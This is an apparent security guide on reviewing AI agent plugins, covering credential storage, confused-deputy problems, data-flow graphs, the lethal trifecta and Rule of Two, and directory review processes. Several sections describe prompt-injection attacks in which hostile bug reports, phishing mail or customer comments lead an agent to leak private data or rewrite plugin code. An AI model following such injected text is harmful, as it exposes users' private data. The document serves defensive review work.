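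When a user turns on a plugin, Claude Code asks for the plugin's settings. According to Anthropic's manifest reference, it saves sensitive values in the operating system's secure credential store and the rest in the user's `settings.json`. It can insert a sensitive value into the settings of an MCP server, but if a skill refers to the value, the model sees only a placeholder. This protection is useful because the model can't accidentally include a token in a chat message if it never reads the token.

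Hooks are exempt from the protection and receive even the sensitive options. If the release-notes plugin asked for a chat token, `check_setup.py` would receive it at the start of each session, even if the script only checked the Python version. A reviewer who finds a secret among a plugin's options should therefore assume, when reading the plugin's hooks, that every one of them has it.

The plugin's manifest also determines which options count as sensitive. If the author forgets to mark an access token as sensitive, Claude Code saves it in the ordinary settings file and can insert it into a skill's text. Reviewers can easily find this mistake by reading the manifest. Recent versions of `claude plugin validate` also warn about headers that seem to contain a credential, but a package that produces no warning may still contain secrets elsewhere.

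### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the confused deputy in a 1988 paper of that name. A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a system folder that held both its usage statistics and the billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records. The compiler had authority from the computer's owners and instructions from the user, and it had no way to specify which authority to use for each request.

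An agent with the release-notes plugin is in a similar position because it can read the team's private reports and post in its chat, while a stranger who files a bug report can do neither. If the stranger's report contains a prompt injection and the model follows it, the agent could copy a private report into a channel that customers read. Each service would receive a valid token with the right scope, so checking tokens wouldn't stop the leak.

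The NSA describes a real case of this kind without using the term. Users of the GitHub MCP server gave its tools blanket permission to act for them, in some cases across all their public and private repositories. Malicious or compromised tools could then read private content and publish it in a public repository. A token limited to one repository would have prevented this leak, but not harmful changes within that repository.

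MCP's documents mostly use "confused deputy" for a narrower problem. Some MCP servers identify themselves to an outside service the same way no matter which client is calling. The service may have stored the user's earlier approval of the server and skip its consent page, even though the request comes from an attacker's client. *Security Best Practices* requires such servers to ask the user about each new client first. This fixes the sign-in problem but doesn't stop the hostile bug report attack, because in that case the user did approve the client. A reviewer who reads that a server has "confused deputy protection" should ask which of the two problems it covers.

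### Runs that no user starts

Some sessions start or continue without anyone typing a request. A scheduled task starts the agent on a timer, for example to draft release notes every Friday night. Notes by dsebastien, a Claude Code user, distinguish these tasks from channels, which bring outside events into a session.

Anthropic's *Channels reference*, written while the feature was a research preview, describes a channel as a local MCP server that passes messages from a chat app, or alerts from another system, into an open session. The model receives each message marked with its source and may respond by reading files or running commands. A channel can also have a tool for sending replies, which lets outsiders receive text from the session as well as put text into it. The user has to name the channel when starting the session, even if the plugin is already installed. During the preview, Anthropic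 also kept a list of approved channels.

Anthropic warns that a channel that doesn't check senders allows prompt injection. The check has to apply to the person, not the chat room, or anyone in an approved group could message the agent. The Telegram and Discord channels add users to the list of approved senders after they confirm a code in the Claude Code session. But this shows only which account sent a message, not who wrote the text in it. An approved colleague might forward a customer's email, and an alert about a failed test might quote text from a stranger's code.

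The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. In Claude Code, a call that needs approval opens a dialog, and the session waits for an answer. A task running overnight with nobody at the keyboard would therefore stop at the first such call unless the user had already allowed it. This gives users a reason to approve whole tools in advance, before seeing what the agent will read or send. They also have a reason to grant scopes in advance, because they won't be there to approve an additional one in the browser.

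Claude Code can also send the approval request through a channel, so that the user can answer by phone. The answer applies to one call, and dialogs about trusting a project or an MCP server must still be answered on the computer. Anyone who can reply through the channel can approve tool calls, so Anthropic advises users to allow only senders they trust to do so. The channel's server receives a short description and at most 200 characters of the arguments, controls how much of this the user sees, and turns the reply into a yes or no. The user could approve a long command after seeing only its beginning. A faulty or malicious server could also report a yes that nobody gave, so a reviewer should count the power to approve tool calls as part of such a plugin's reach.

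For unattended runs, limits that work without a person matter more than approval prompts. In Codex, a user can restrict a plugin's server to named tools and set the approval mode for each one. The Friday task could have the tool that reads bug reports but not the one that posts, and save its draft as a file for someone to read on Monday before posting it. A hostile bug report could still distort the draft, but the task would have no tool for posting it.

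### Questions for each connection

A reviewer should answer the same questions separately for each account a plugin connects to, even if one server handles several accounts. The last column gives possible answers for the release-notes plugin's connection to the team's chat.

| Question | What to find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Does the server act as the user, a bot or a shared account? | A bot that the whole team uses |
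| Scopes | What did the user approve, and what does the server's own token allow? | The user approved posting, but the bot can also read messages |
| Read or write | Which tools change or send something, and can anyone undo it? | Posting, which people may see before anyone deletes it |
| Destination | Who receives the arguments and the results? | The server's operator, the chat company and everyone in the channel |
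| Trigger | Can a timer, a hook or an outside message start a call? | The Friday task, unless the user removes the posting tool |
| Revocation | Who can cancel each token, and what else would stop working? | The chat's administrator, and other tools may use the same bot |

The reviewer should test revocation before anyone needs it. In May 2026, the NSA criticized MCP for leaving token renewal and cancellation to implementers. The MCP version released that July clarified how clients request refresh tokens, which the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards, links to long-running tasks. These tokens let a scheduled task continue for weeks after the user last signed in. To test revocation, the reviewer should cancel the client's access and then call a tool. The server must refuse an invalid token, so if the call still works, the cancellation has not taken effect. Even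 if the call fails, the server's own token for the chat may remain valid, and the administrator has to cancel it in the chat's settings.

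## Working out the reach of a whole plugin

A plugin's components can pass data to each other, so a reviewer who examines each one separately may underestimate what they can do together. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with two skills that the public catalogue ClawHub had labeled clean. One skill reads Outlook mail and the other sends email. The researchers put a phishing message in a test inbox and asked the agent to check the mail and "handle what's needed". The agent emailed contract amounts and vendor names to the attacker's address. When the researchers removed the sending skill and repeated the test, the agent sent nothing.

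### The procedure

A reviewer can look for such combinations by drawing how data moves through the plugin. The security company Invariant Labs introduced a method of this kind under the name toxic flow analysis, and Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026) describes it as a primary technique for finding unsafe data paths in agents. For a single plugin, a reviewer can do the work by hand:

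1. List the components in the installed copy, including hooks, background programs and dependencies that the manifest doesn't mention.
2. For each component, record what it reads, changes, sends and starts, whose identity it uses, and whether it can change after the review.
3. Draw an arrow wherever data can move from one place to another. Include the agent, which can copy one tool's result into another tool's arguments, and any files that two components share.
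4. Mark the private sources and the exits. An exit is a point where data leaves the user's control, such as a chat post or a network request.
5. Follow every path from a source to an exit.
6. Decide which paths the task needs, remove what it doesn't need, and draw the graph again.

The identity in step 2 is the user or account whose permissions the component has. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) calls this a principal, and calls everything a principal can access directly its domain. Step 2 establishes each component's domain, and the arrows add what it can reach through other components.

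If the reviewer isn't sure whether data can move between two places, they should draw the arrow. They should leave it out only if something enforces the limit, such as a sandbox or a missing scope. An instruction in `SKILL.md` not to post customer names doesn't count as enforcement.

The combined reach of the plugin is the transitive closure of this graph, which links two places whenever data can get from the first to the second in one or more steps. In symbols, let *E* be the set of arrows, *S* the private sources and *X* the exits:

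```
E⁺ = all pairs (u, v) such that one or more arrows in E lead from u to v
L  = all pairs (s, x) in E⁺ with s in S and x in X
```

*E*⁺ is the combined reach, and *L* lists the ways private data could get out. If *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on are the arrows that each component creates, then a reviewer who examines the components separately finds only the left side of this relation:

```
E₁⁺ ∪ E₂⁺ ∪ …  ⊆  (E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ …)⁺
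```

The right side can be larger because a path may enter the agent through one component's arrow and leave through another's. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) cite a similar formal result by Spera, that agents that can't reach a forbidden capability separately may reach it in combination. They note that the result doesn't predict how often this happens in real catalogues.

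### An invented example: the weekly sales report

Suppose a plugin posts a sales summary in a team's chat every Monday. Following the plugin's skill, the agent fetches last week's orders from the customer database, runs a script that draws a chart, and posts the result. At the start of each session, a hook checks that the charting software is installed. The user has entered a database token in the plugin's settings, and the client passes the token to every hook, as Claude Code does.

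| Component | Reads | Changes or sends | What starts it | Identity | Can it change after review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Nothing by itself | Nothing by itself | The model | The agent's | With a plugin update |
| Chart script | The user's files | Files, and data to any network address | The model | The user's | Yes, if it doesn't fix the version of its charting library |
| Session-start hook | The user's files and the database token | Files, and data to any network address | The client | The user's | With a plugin update |
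| Customer-database server | Customer records | Nothing | The model | A read-only database account | Yes, its operator can change it |
| Chat server | Nothing | Posts in the sales channel | The model | A bot | Yes, its operator can change it |
| Monday run | Nothing by itself | Nothing by itself | A timer | The user's | Yes, the user can edit it |

The private sources are the user's files, the customer records and the database token. The exits are chat posts, the script's network access and the hook's network access. The count below depends on these assumptions:

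- Both servers are remote and do only what their tool lists describe, so the database server sends records to the agent and nowhere else.
- The agent can read and write the user's files and run the chart script. The client blocks all other commands and web tools.
- The script and the hook run outside a sandbox.
- The client keeps the token in secure storage, so the token isn't among the user's files and neither the model nor the script receives it.
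- Nobody approves individual tool calls during the Monday run.

Under these assumptions, the graph has the following arrows:

| Who moves the data | Arrows |
|---|---|
| Chart script | files → script, script → files, script → script's network |
| Hook | files → hook, token → hook, hook → files, hook → hook's network |
| Database server | records → agent |
| Chat server | agent → chat |
| Agent, using the client's tools | files → agent, agent → files, agent → script, script → agent |

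A reviewer who takes one row at a time finds only three of the nine possible pairs of source and exit. The script can send files over its network connection, and the hook can send files and the token over its own. The database server has a private source but no exit, and the chat server has an exit but no private source, so a reviewer could reasonably approve either one alone.

With all the arrows in one graph, every source has a path to every exit:

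| Source | To the chat | To the script's network | To the hook's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | files → agent → chat | files → script → network | files → hook → network |
| Records | records → agent → chat | records → agent → script → network | records → agent → files → hook → network |
| Token | token → hook → files → agent → chat | token → hook → files → script → network | token → hook → network |

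Sending the order records out through the hook's network access takes two sessions. The agent could save the orders in a file during the first session, and the hook could read the file and send it when the next one starts. Someone who watched only the first session would see an ordinary file appear on the disk.

The hook adds little to the plugin, since the script could check for the charting software itself. Removing the hook eliminates the five pairs in the bottom row and right-hand column. The script needs no network access to draw a chart from data the agent gives it, so the reviewer can require a sandbox that blocks the network. That eliminates two more pairs, leaving only the path from the files to the chat and the path from the records to the chat.

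The sandbox still doesn't provide what Saltzer and Schroeder call confinement, which would let a borrowed program use data without being able to release them. The script can return a private file's contents to the agent, and the agent can post them. To prevent this, the reviewer would also have to limit which files the script can read or check what the agent posts.

The same graph can show what an outsider could change if the reviewer starts from text that outsiders write and follows the arrows to anything the plugin can alter. Suppose the customer records include a comments field. A hostile comment could reach the agent, and the agent can write files. If it can write to the plugin's own folder, it could rewrite the script or the hook, and the plugin would run unreviewed code next Monday. Making the folder read-only for the agent would remove that path.

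### Least privilege, the lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The graph shows which paths exist, but the reviewer needs a rule for deciding which ones to accept. The oldest is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should have only the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They gave three reasons, on a page reproduced in Levchenko's course slides, *Principles* (2017). Least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error, reduces the ways privileged programs can interact, and leaves fewer programs to audit if someone misuses a privilege. The second reason applies directly to plugins, because each unnecessary privilege may complete a path that starts in another component.

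In the sales example, least privilege requires more than the two changes already made. The script and the agent need access to one working folder, not all the user's files. If the report contains only totals, the database tool should return totals instead of individual records.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a more recent rule for prompt injection, which is to avoid combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The attack on the release-notes plugin through a hostile bug report depended on all three. Willison argues that vendors can fix such vulnerabilities in their own products but can't protect users who combine tools from different sources, so these users should avoid having all three together.

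The sales plugin has all three properties because customers write the comments field. Removing the hook and blocking the script's network access don't change this, since the agent can still read comments and post in the chat. Only employees can read the channel, but the agent could post a link there whose address contains customer data, and Willison counts even a link for a user to click as a way to send data out. If the database tool returned only totals, the comments would no longer reach the agent.

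Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta requires supervision, such as a person's approval. The Monday run has all three and no supervision. Saving a draft for someone to check, as with the release notes, would satisfy the rule only if the hook and the script also lost their network access. A reviewer who looked only at the chat tool would miss that the hook and the script can also send data out.

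Meta counts properties within one session and restarts the count when a new session begins with a fresh context. This works only if nothing carries hostile text from one session to the next. The sales plugin's files could carry it, so the reviewer should treat two sessions that share a folder as one. Meta also admits that the rule fits background processes badly when human approval is disruptive or ineffective, and the Monday run is such a process.

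The trifecta and the Rule of Two differ over harm that doesn't involve theft. In a later post, *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) praised Meta's rule for including changes of state, which the trifecta leaves out, but objected that Meta's diagram labeled the combination of untrusted input and changes of state "safe". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the rule's second property covers any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter to the user's security. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading makes the rule sounder, but a reviewer who applies it has to decide which systems are sensitive before counting how many of the rule's properties a plugin has.

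The three rules differ most clearly if the report must summarize customers' comments. Least privilege allows the plugin to read comments and post in the chat, because the job requires both. Willison advises avoiding that combination, which would mean giving up either the summary or the automatic post. Meta would accept the combination if a person approved each post.

Least privilege is the best rule to apply first because it is the only one of the three that deals with the hook properly. A malicious hook could send the token to its author without any prompt injection, so removing the comments field would satisfy both newer rules but wouldn't prevent this. Meta says its rule supplements least privilege and doesn't cover excessive privileges or the agent's own mistakes. But least privilege sets no limit on what a job may require, so the Rule of Two is a useful second check. It can show that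 a job needs a person's approval even after the reviewer has removed everything unnecessary.

### Automating the analysis

Reviewers can't draw every graph by hand for a catalogue with thousands of skills. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-phase audit carried out partly by language-model agents. The first phase looks for malicious patterns, dangerous dependencies and unreasonable permissions. The second compares the capabilities declared in a skill's documentation with those in its code, and classifies the result as a match, too much declared, too little declared, or a mix of the last two. The third looks for dangerous combinations with other skills.

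The second phase would help with the sales plugin. If the hook was documented as checking for charting software but its code also opened a network connection, the audit should report an undeclared capability. A reviewer working by hand can make the same comparison in step 2. But a match shows only that the documentation is accurate. The email-sending skill in the Outlook test, for example, could have matched its documentation.

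In the third phase, the audit labels what each skill can output and which inputs would be dangerous for it. Nine rules then pair the labels. For example, a skill that outputs sensitive data and a skill that sends data over the network could together leak that data. Matching labels takes much less computing than trying every combination of skills, but it doesn't show that data can pass from one skill to the other.

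Guo and colleagues audited the 2,500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub as of 16 March 2026. They reported no findings for 247 skills (9.9%), approved 59.8% with minor findings, and marked 30.4% "conditional", a verdict for minor discrepancies or findings that need manual review. They conclude that over 90% of popular skills failed rigorous standards, but this figure includes the 59.8% that their own audit approved. A fairer summary is that about three in ten needed further review. That proportion was similar among more and less popular skills, so download counts are a poor substitute for a review.

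The verdicts also depend on which language model does the audit. When Guo and colleagues audited the 20 most downloaded skills with eight models, the share of conditional verdicts ranged from 5% to 45%. Nex-N1, the model they chose for the large audit, gave 10%. They didn't check the verdicts against skills already known to be harmful or harmless, so their results can't show whether the strict or the lenient models were right.

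They also report that the 499 skills with at least one risky link form a single connected network with 75,373 connections, and infer that the risks are systemic. But they connect any two skills that share a type of risk, which by itself makes a large connected network likely. Two skills that could both leak data are connected even if neither can pass anything to the other.

Li, Fu and colleagues built a simple label matcher, inspired by SkillProbe, as a baseline for their own tool, KnotScryer. They tested a random sample of 500 of the matcher's links, of which 16.5% worked. KnotScryer links one skill to another only if four conditions hold: the second skill accepts the type of data that the first produces, the agent can see the first skill's output, the agent can control the second skill's input, and the skills' files contain evidence for this. From 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labeled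 clean, KnotScryer produced 612 dangerous chains. In attacks on three agent programs running the model GLM-5.1, 85.6% of attempts succeeded.

KnotScryer does better on false alarms in this comparison, but it also seems to miss a great deal. On a smaller set of 1,062 popular skills, the label matcher produced 829,462 links and KnotScryer produced 13 chains. In Hermes, one of the three agent programs, 40.8% of the sampled links worked. If the sample was representative, more than 300,000 of the matcher's links would work there. Li, Fu and colleagues say they can't measure what share of all dangerous chains KnotScryer finds. They also exclude data that moves through shared file paths or environment variables without the agent passing it on. The sales plugin's hook could receive the token and the customer records in those ways.

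People who run a catalogue of thousands of skills can use a short list of likely chains to decide which skills to examine first. A reviewer with one plugin has few enough components to map every connection between them, and should prefer a false alarm to a missed path.

### When almost every plugin has a path

This method will find a path from private data to an exit in most useful plugins, because people install plugins to read something and send a result somewhere. Wang and colleagues' results show how many warnings this can produce. They labeled 1,520 ClawHub skills with eight capabilities, such as reading files and making network requests, and defined ten forbidden combinations. By that standard, 57.2% of the skills were unsafe on their own. Of the 211,575 possible pairs among the other 651 skills, 22.25% had a forbidden combination.

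Most of these warnings were wrong. One person checked 200 of them after seeing the verdicts of two language models. From this check, Wang and colleagues estimate that 18.2% of the warnings identified real risks. For the most common combination, reading files and making network requests, only 2 of the 20 warnings in the sample did. In some cases, the software counted a phrase in the documentation as a capability, an error that a person reading the code could avoid. In others, both capabilities were real but no plausible task would combine them harmfully.

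A path alone is therefore a poor reason to reject a plugin, because risk also depends on how likely the harm is. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) separates the probability that an agent follows a path from the probability that harm results if it does. Multiplying these two probabilities, neither of which is in the graph, gives the probability that the path leads to harm.

Those probabilities are hard to use in a review because they change with the model and the client. In Li, Fu and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.5 as the model, attacks on the same 612 chains succeeded 51.1% of the time in one agent program and 96.9% in another. Wang and colleagues directly asked three Claude models to download and run an unknown program. Haiku 4.5 issued both the download and run commands in all nine trials, Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight of nine, and Sonnet 4.6 refused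 every time. A user can switch models in a moment without changing the plugin's paths.

Wang and colleagues also tested the same request with different skills installed. Six models from other companies agreed to it in 17 of 18 trials with no skills and in 11 of 18 with the risky pair, so installing the pair didn't make these models more willing to do harm. This supports treating reach and likelihood as separate questions. However, the test used an explicit request, so it doesn't show how the models would react to hostile text in a customer record.

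The graph is most reliable when it shows no path. If no component that receives the token can pass it to the agent, no prompt injection can make the agent post the token, whatever model the user runs. This conclusion holds only if the reviewer has found every arrow, so an undeclared capability or a later change to a component can invalidate it.

To assess the paths that do exist, the reviewer has to know what the task requires. A sales report needs a path from the customer database to the chat, but the team can narrow it by sending totals instead of records, limiting the bot to one channel and having someone read the draft. The task doesn't require the user's other files to reach the chat, so the reviewer should ask the team to close that path.

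The number of paths is useful for comparing versions of one plugin, as long as the reviewer keeps the same sources, exits and assumptions. It isn't a safety score. Dividing the user's files into work and personal files would raise the count from nine to twelve without changing the plugin, and one path that carries a password may matter more than several that carry sales totals.

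## How plugin directories and organisations review plugins

A directory or organization can examine five things about a plugin: who publishes it (identity), what its descriptions and instructions contain (text), what its programs contain (code), what it does when run (behavior), and what its access allows it to do (reach). Published rules describe the promised checks but not how often those checks catch a bad plugin.

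### OpenAI's review before publication

As of November 2026, OpenAI reviews plugins before they enter the public directory that ChatGPT and Codex share. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes these steps:

1. The publisher verifies their identity as an individual or a business. The directory shows the verified name.
2. The publisher uploads the package. Automated checks examine the listing details and scan every skill, including its supporting files.
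3. If the plugin has a remote MCP server, the publisher proves control of the server's domain by placing a token there. OpenAI then connects to the server and scans its tools.
4. For a plugin with a server, the publisher also supplies five positive and three negative test cases, a video and, if the server requires sign-in, a test account with sample data.
5. The review team approves or rejects the plugin, and the publisher of an approved plugin chooses when to publish it.

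A positive test case contains a request, the tools it should trigger and the expected result. A negative test case contains a request the plugin should not carry out. For the release-notes plugin, a positive case could be "List the bugs we fixed since version 2.3", and a negative one could be "Delete bug report 412".

These cases test how a plugin behaves, but the publisher writes them. OpenAI fixes their number, so a server with thirty tools needs no more cases than a server with two. The cases should help reviewers find a plugin that is broken or does less than it promises, but a publisher with something to hide would choose cases that don't reveal it.

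OpenAI requires every skill to pass safety and security scans, which can take up to two hours, but plugins that contain only skills need no test cases or test account. If the release-notes plugin had only its skill and `collect_changes.py`, the publisher wouldn't have to demonstrate what the script does, even though it would run on the user's machine.

It is also unclear how much of the review is done by people. The submission guide refers throughout to a review team that tests the plugin, while OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* state only that OpenAI "may perform automated scans or manual reviews".

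OpenAI doesn't accept packages with lifecycle hooks into the public directory. The publisher of the release-notes plugin would have to remove `check_setup.py` and its settings, or ask users to install the plugin manually in the Codex desktop app. The rule means that no plugin from the directory can use a hook to start a command at every session, whoever published it. But plugins with hooks still reach users, without the directory's review. A reviewer who finds a plugin in the directory should check whether the team plans to install that version or a fuller one from the publisher's website.

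OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* also forbid a general-purpose tool that runs operations the server hasn't listed separately. Without this rule, a developer could submit a harmless-looking tool called `run_action` that the model could use to delete records.

### What tool annotations declare

An annotation is a label that an MCP server attaches to a tool to describe its effects. OpenAI requires every tool to set three of them to true or false. The last two columns apply OpenAI's definitions to the release-notes plugin:

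| Annotation | Meaning of "true" | Reading a bug report | Posting in the team's chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | True | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete, overwrite or do something irreversible | False | True, because people may read a post before anyone deletes it |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool can reach the public internet or an open-ended set of recipients | False, if the tracker is a private workspace | False for a private channel, true if customers can read it |

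The open-world annotation describes what a tool can reach, not who wrote the text it returns. A tool with the annotation set to false can still return a prompt injection if, for example, it reads a team's private tracker where strangers can file reports.

The server's operator writes the annotations, and clients may act on them. According to Anthropic, Claude can use them to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, so a tool marked read-only may run without a prompt for each call. If the operator marked the posting tool as read-only, by mistake or on purpose, the agent might post without asking. OpenAI warns that annotations don't grant permission or replace authorization checks, and it lists annotations that don't match a tool's behavior as a common reason for rejection.

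A reviewer can check each tool's label against its behaviour by calling the tool in a test account and seeing what changed. A single change disproves a read-only label. Finding no change is weaker evidence that the label is correct, because the tool may write only when it receives certain arguments, or may save data on the operator's own server. Limiting the scopes of the server's own token is more reliable than trusting the label.

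OpenAI's guidelines no longer require publishers to justify each annotation in writing, although two of its other documents still ask for this. A written justification can't override an annotation. If a server marks a tool as able to make changes but the publisher says the tool is "functionally read-only", OpenAI tells the publisher to correct the server.

### How an update goes through OpenAI's system

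Changes to a plugin's skills or listing require a new package and a new review, but changes to its server don't. OpenAI scans each published server daily and compares its tools, including their descriptions, arguments and annotations, with the definitions in the directory.

Suppose the operator of the release-notes server adds a tool that closes bug reports, lets the posting tool accept several channels, and deletes a search tool, all on the same day. When the next scan finds these changes, OpenAI removes the search tool immediately. The new tool stays unavailable until it passes automated checks. If the checks flag the change to the posting tool, OpenAI holds that change and keeps the old definition live, but the other changes can still go ahead. The operator can appeal to the review team, which pauses automatic updates. An unfinished check doesn't count as approval, even if it has found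 nothing wrong.

This is an improvement on reviewing a server once, because if an operator adds a hostile instruction to a tool's description after approval, a scan examines the new text. However, OpenAI states that it "retains the definition, not a copy of your server implementation". If the operator made the posting tool copy every message to another address without changing its definition, the scan would find no difference. OpenAI also tells developers that server fixes and changes to live results don't need a new scan or submission if they keep to the published definition.

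Holding an update can leave the model with the old description while the server runs the new code, because server changes take effect as soon as the operator deploys them. OpenAI asks developers to keep their servers compatible with the old definition in the meantime. Honest developers have good reason to comply, since the plugin may otherwise stop working, but a dishonest one could use the approved description to hide what the new code does.

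### Anthropic's directories

Anthropic reviews plugins separately from remote MCP servers, which it lists as connectors. If a plugin's publisher also runs the remote MCP server that the plugin uses, Anthropic asks them to submit both.

Anthropic reads a plugin's files from a GitHub repository and checks that the submitter's account can push changes to it. The publisher answers questions about how the plugin handles data, such as whether it sends data to services other than its declared connectors. Anthropic then checks the newest commit (a saved state of the repository) against its rules and runs a security scan. A version can pass, fail or wait for a person to read it. By default, an Anthropic reviewer publishes each version that passes, but Anthropic can allow later versions of a plugin to be published automatically.

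If a new version fails or has to wait, the directory keeps offering the last published one. This gives more protection than OpenAI's held tool updates, because here the old version includes the old code. If the security scan fails a new version, later versions must also wait until a reviewer clears the plugin. These protections don't cover code on a remote server.

Connectors get a lighter review at first. Anthropic scans each submission for compliance with its policy and, by default, lists it with the label "Community". Anthropic's reviewers test every tool only if it selects the connector for the label "Verified", which it may do for connectors it considers highly useful. Someone reviewing a Community connector should therefore not assume that anyone at Anthropic has tried its tools. The criteria and the way the tools run are the same under both labels.

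Anthropic's criteria also prohibit tools that can both read and write through one general request function, because a single annotation couldn't describe such a tool accurately. They allow tools that build their own queries if the tools' descriptions name the service they query. Anthropic also forbids hidden or encoded instructions and instructions that tell the model to fetch more instructions from an outside source. The second ban is useful because a skill that loads its instructions from a website could change after any scan.

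| What the review examines | OpenAI's directory | Anthropic's plugin directory | Anthropic's connector directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Verified person or business, and control of the server's domain | Write access to the repository | Verified contact details and the right to use the service |
| Text | Listing, skills and tool definitions | Listing, skills and other plugin files | Tool descriptions |
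| Code | The skills' supporting files | The plugin's files at each commit | The server's code stays with its operator |
| Behavior | Eight test cases for plugins with a server | No test cases among the submission steps | A test of each tool, for Verified connectors |
| Reach | No hooks and no general-purpose tool | The publisher's answers about data handling | Separate tools for reading and writing |

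Claude Code users can also install from Anthropic's community marketplace, where Anthropic ties each screened plugin to a specific commit. Anthropic warns in its plugin repository's README, copied by aah-stack in *Claude Code Plugins Directory*, that it doesn't control which servers and files plugins include and can't verify that they won't change.

Approval in one of these directories is weak evidence about the same plugin in another client, because Agent Plugins 1.0 doesn't cover permissions, publisher identity or signatures. For example, a publisher can put OpenAI's test cases in `plugin.json`, but only in a section reserved for OpenAI. Another client can install the same package without using those cases, and its marketplace may never have reviewed the plugin.

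### GitHub and DeepSeek

GitHub hosts many plugins, but anyone with an account can create a public repository, so a plugin's presence there isn't evidence that it was reviewed. A reviewer should look at the repository's history of changes and the settings that maintainers can use to protect their code.

The difference matters for DeepSeek Harness, an open-source agent that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in August 2026. DeepSeek sends users who want community plugins to a GitHub topic, a label that repository owners add themselves. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026), there were about 35,000 third-party plugins by early November, and roughly 60% of active users had made or installed at least one. DeepSeek plans an official marketplace and better plugin security, but the reports of its announcement describe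 no review rules.

Harness has an experimental feature for adding third-party plugin indexes, the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *DeepSeek Harness不可错过的12款神器！还有崔添翼推荐的* (2026). Users can browse and install plugins from these indexes inside the application, which may make the plugins look more official than they are. Plugins can also replace the application's built-in functions, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，第三方插件增至3.5万个* (2026), so a carelessly chosen plugin could affect existing functions as well as the feature it adds.

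DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* advises users to install only plugins that are from trusted sources and "have been reviewed". It doesn't specify who should review them, and without an official marketplace, the user or their employer has to do it. The policy's advice to run Harness in a virtual machine or container with limited privileges is easier to follow, and it limits what a plugin can reach even if nobody has reviewed it.

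### Version pins, hashes and signatures

If a reviewer approves version 1.4.0 of the release-notes plugin and a colleague installs that version a week later, the colleague may get different files, depending on what the version pin records.

| Record | What a match proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | The publisher gave both copies the same label | That the files are the same |
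| Branch or tag | Both copies came from the same named point in the repository | That nobody has moved the name to different files |
| Commit hash | Both copies came from the same saved state of the repository | That the files are safe, or that they don't download other code |
| Content hash of a package | Both packages have identical contents | That the contents are safe, or who made them |
| Signature | Someone with a particular key or identity signed this exact package | That the signer was honest or had read the code |

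A content hash is a short value calculated from a file. Changing a single character changes the hash, and finding a different file with the same hash is impractical if the hash function is sound. A reviewer can record the hash of the approved package, and a colleague can recalculate it before installing to check that the package is the same. A valid signature adds evidence of who signed the package, but it helps only if the colleague knows whose signature to expect.

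In Claude Code, a version number mainly controls updates. According to Anthropic, setting one keeps a plugin at that version until the author changes it, with some exceptions, such as plugins from a marketplace hosted on claude.ai. A commit hash is better for a security review. A marketplace entry can identify a plugin by `ref` (a branch or tag) or by `sha` (an exact commit) (ice-ice-bear, 2026, *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace*). The marketplace itself accepts only a `ref`, so its owner can replace the approved hash with another one. An organization that relies on the hash therefore has to control or monitor the catalogue too.

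ice-ice-bear describes a commit pin as guaranteeing reproducible installs. This is true of the files in the commit, but a plugin that downloads an unpinned package or calls a remote server can still change. Some plugins are harder still to pin. Anthropic allows a marketplace entry to produce a plugin's folder by running a command on the user's machine. The command may produce something different on the colleague's machine, so the reviewer has to examine both the command and the installed copy.

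Anthropic's community marketplace uses commit pins, so Red Hat's claim that Claude Code's marketplace offers no version pinning and no content hashes is too broad. Red Hat's fallback of installing from a tagged release instead of the default branch is still sensible where no commit pin exists, but it works only if the maintainers have prevented anyone from moving the tags.

### Controls inside an organization

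An organization can add its own review of plugins from public directories before its employees use them. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* describes one such review for its Enterprise customers. When someone uploads or edits a third-party skill or plugin, Claude examines the contents, including any hooks, and returns a pass, a warning or a fail. Users can still use a plugin that gets a warning once they acknowledge the warning. A fail blocks the plugin unless an administrator allows that version, and Anthropic still scans the next version. The scan is on by default for organizations that had not chosen a setting before 2 October 2026.

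The scan examines text and code for signs of malice. It doesn't cover MCP servers, skills that a server supplies, or anything already in the organization when the scan was off. It also doesn't run for organizations that use their own encryption keys, Anthropic's zero data retention or its configuration for US health privacy law, though they may have the most sensitive data. Anthropic notes that a pass doesn't rule out unintentional harm. For example, the release-notes skill could pass and still lead the model to post a draft in the wrong channel.

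An allowlist instead names the sources or plugins that employees may use. MPT Solutions' *Your Claude Plugin Marketplace Needs More Than a Git Repo* recommends using Claude Code's `strictKnownMarketplaces` setting to restrict employees to a company marketplace, and having people review the code before it enters. The setting checks only where a plugin comes from, so a company that copied popular plugins into its marketplace without reviewing them would gain little.

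Allowlists can also switch off other checks. In DefenseClaw, a security tool from Cisco, plugins on the allowlist skip the scan during installation. The command that adds a plugin to the list takes its name, not a version or a hash, so a later version could apparently skip the scan too. Anthropic approves one version at a time, which is safer. Blocking a plugin in DefenseClaw stops new installations but doesn't affect copies that employees already have. Administrators have to disable or quarantine those separately, which they might overlook during an incident.

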